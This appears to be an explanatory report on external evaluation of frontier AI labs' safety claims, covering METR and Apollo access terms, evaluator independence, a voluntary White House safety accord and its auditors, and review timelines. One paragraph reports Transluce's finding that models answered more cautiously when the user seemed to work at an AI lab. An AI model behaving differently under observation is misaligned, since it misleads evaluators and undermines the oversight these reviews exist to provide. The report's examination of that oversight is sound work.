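Company staff know the systems best and can start at once, but their employer benefits if the model passes. Anthropic published its internal review of the 2025 report alongside METR's. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could have asked for an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so and recommends that it do so next time.

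Government institutes mostly test models, which provides evidence for a safety case but doesn't check whether the argument as a whole is sound. For example, Anthropic cited testing by the UK's AI Security Institute in its Opus 4.6 report.

Outside evaluators have done most of the published reviewing, under terms that the companies agree to:

| Assessment | Access | The company's control over publication |
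|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 report | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and one formal staff interview | Checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing |
| METR, Opus 4.6 report | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Could veto the whole review; METR reworded one minor issue |
| METR, research speed, October 2026 | Extensive internal evidence | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
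| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

The companies' power to block a verdict has weakened. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and can publish without Anthropic's approval. In an earlier METR pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies also had no right to approve the published report, although METR said the pilot was not designed for robust accountability.

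Evaluators with greater access see more confidential information, so more of the evidence they rely on may have to stay private. This makes their verdicts better informed but harder for the public to check. Anthropic accepts this tradeoff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable but says that some information could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should examine that information and share reasoned conclusions.

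Critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent on these terms. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards. Both fear that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff will befriend them and become reluctant to criticise. But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. Both points seem right, so the access auditors most need also threatens their independence. Replacing the evaluators regularly would help, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch.

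Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. The two complaints suggest opposite biases, so using several unconnected evaluators may be better than looking for one that everybody trusts.

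Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. It is working with the consulting firm Accenture to build capacity for such evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

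OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they can say so if OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments to the White House. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

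Giving assessors more access may not stop models from behaving differently under observation. Krywko reports that Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator with an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

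Reviewers also have little time. METR's 2025 review took about ten weeks, and Anthropic had released newer models before it appeared. The first review of the Opus 4.6 report took two weeks to draft, and the model was already in public use during that time. Neither review could have informed the decision to release the model it covered, although both could affect how Anthropic used that model afterwards and assessed the next one.

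On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. The White House has set deadlines for hiring auditors.

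In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee review by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

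Auditors under the accord could start a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against. Their task is narrower than METR's was. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitors run as intended without checking whether a model could do harm that the monitors wouldn't detect. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Six companies now have to find such experts at the same time.
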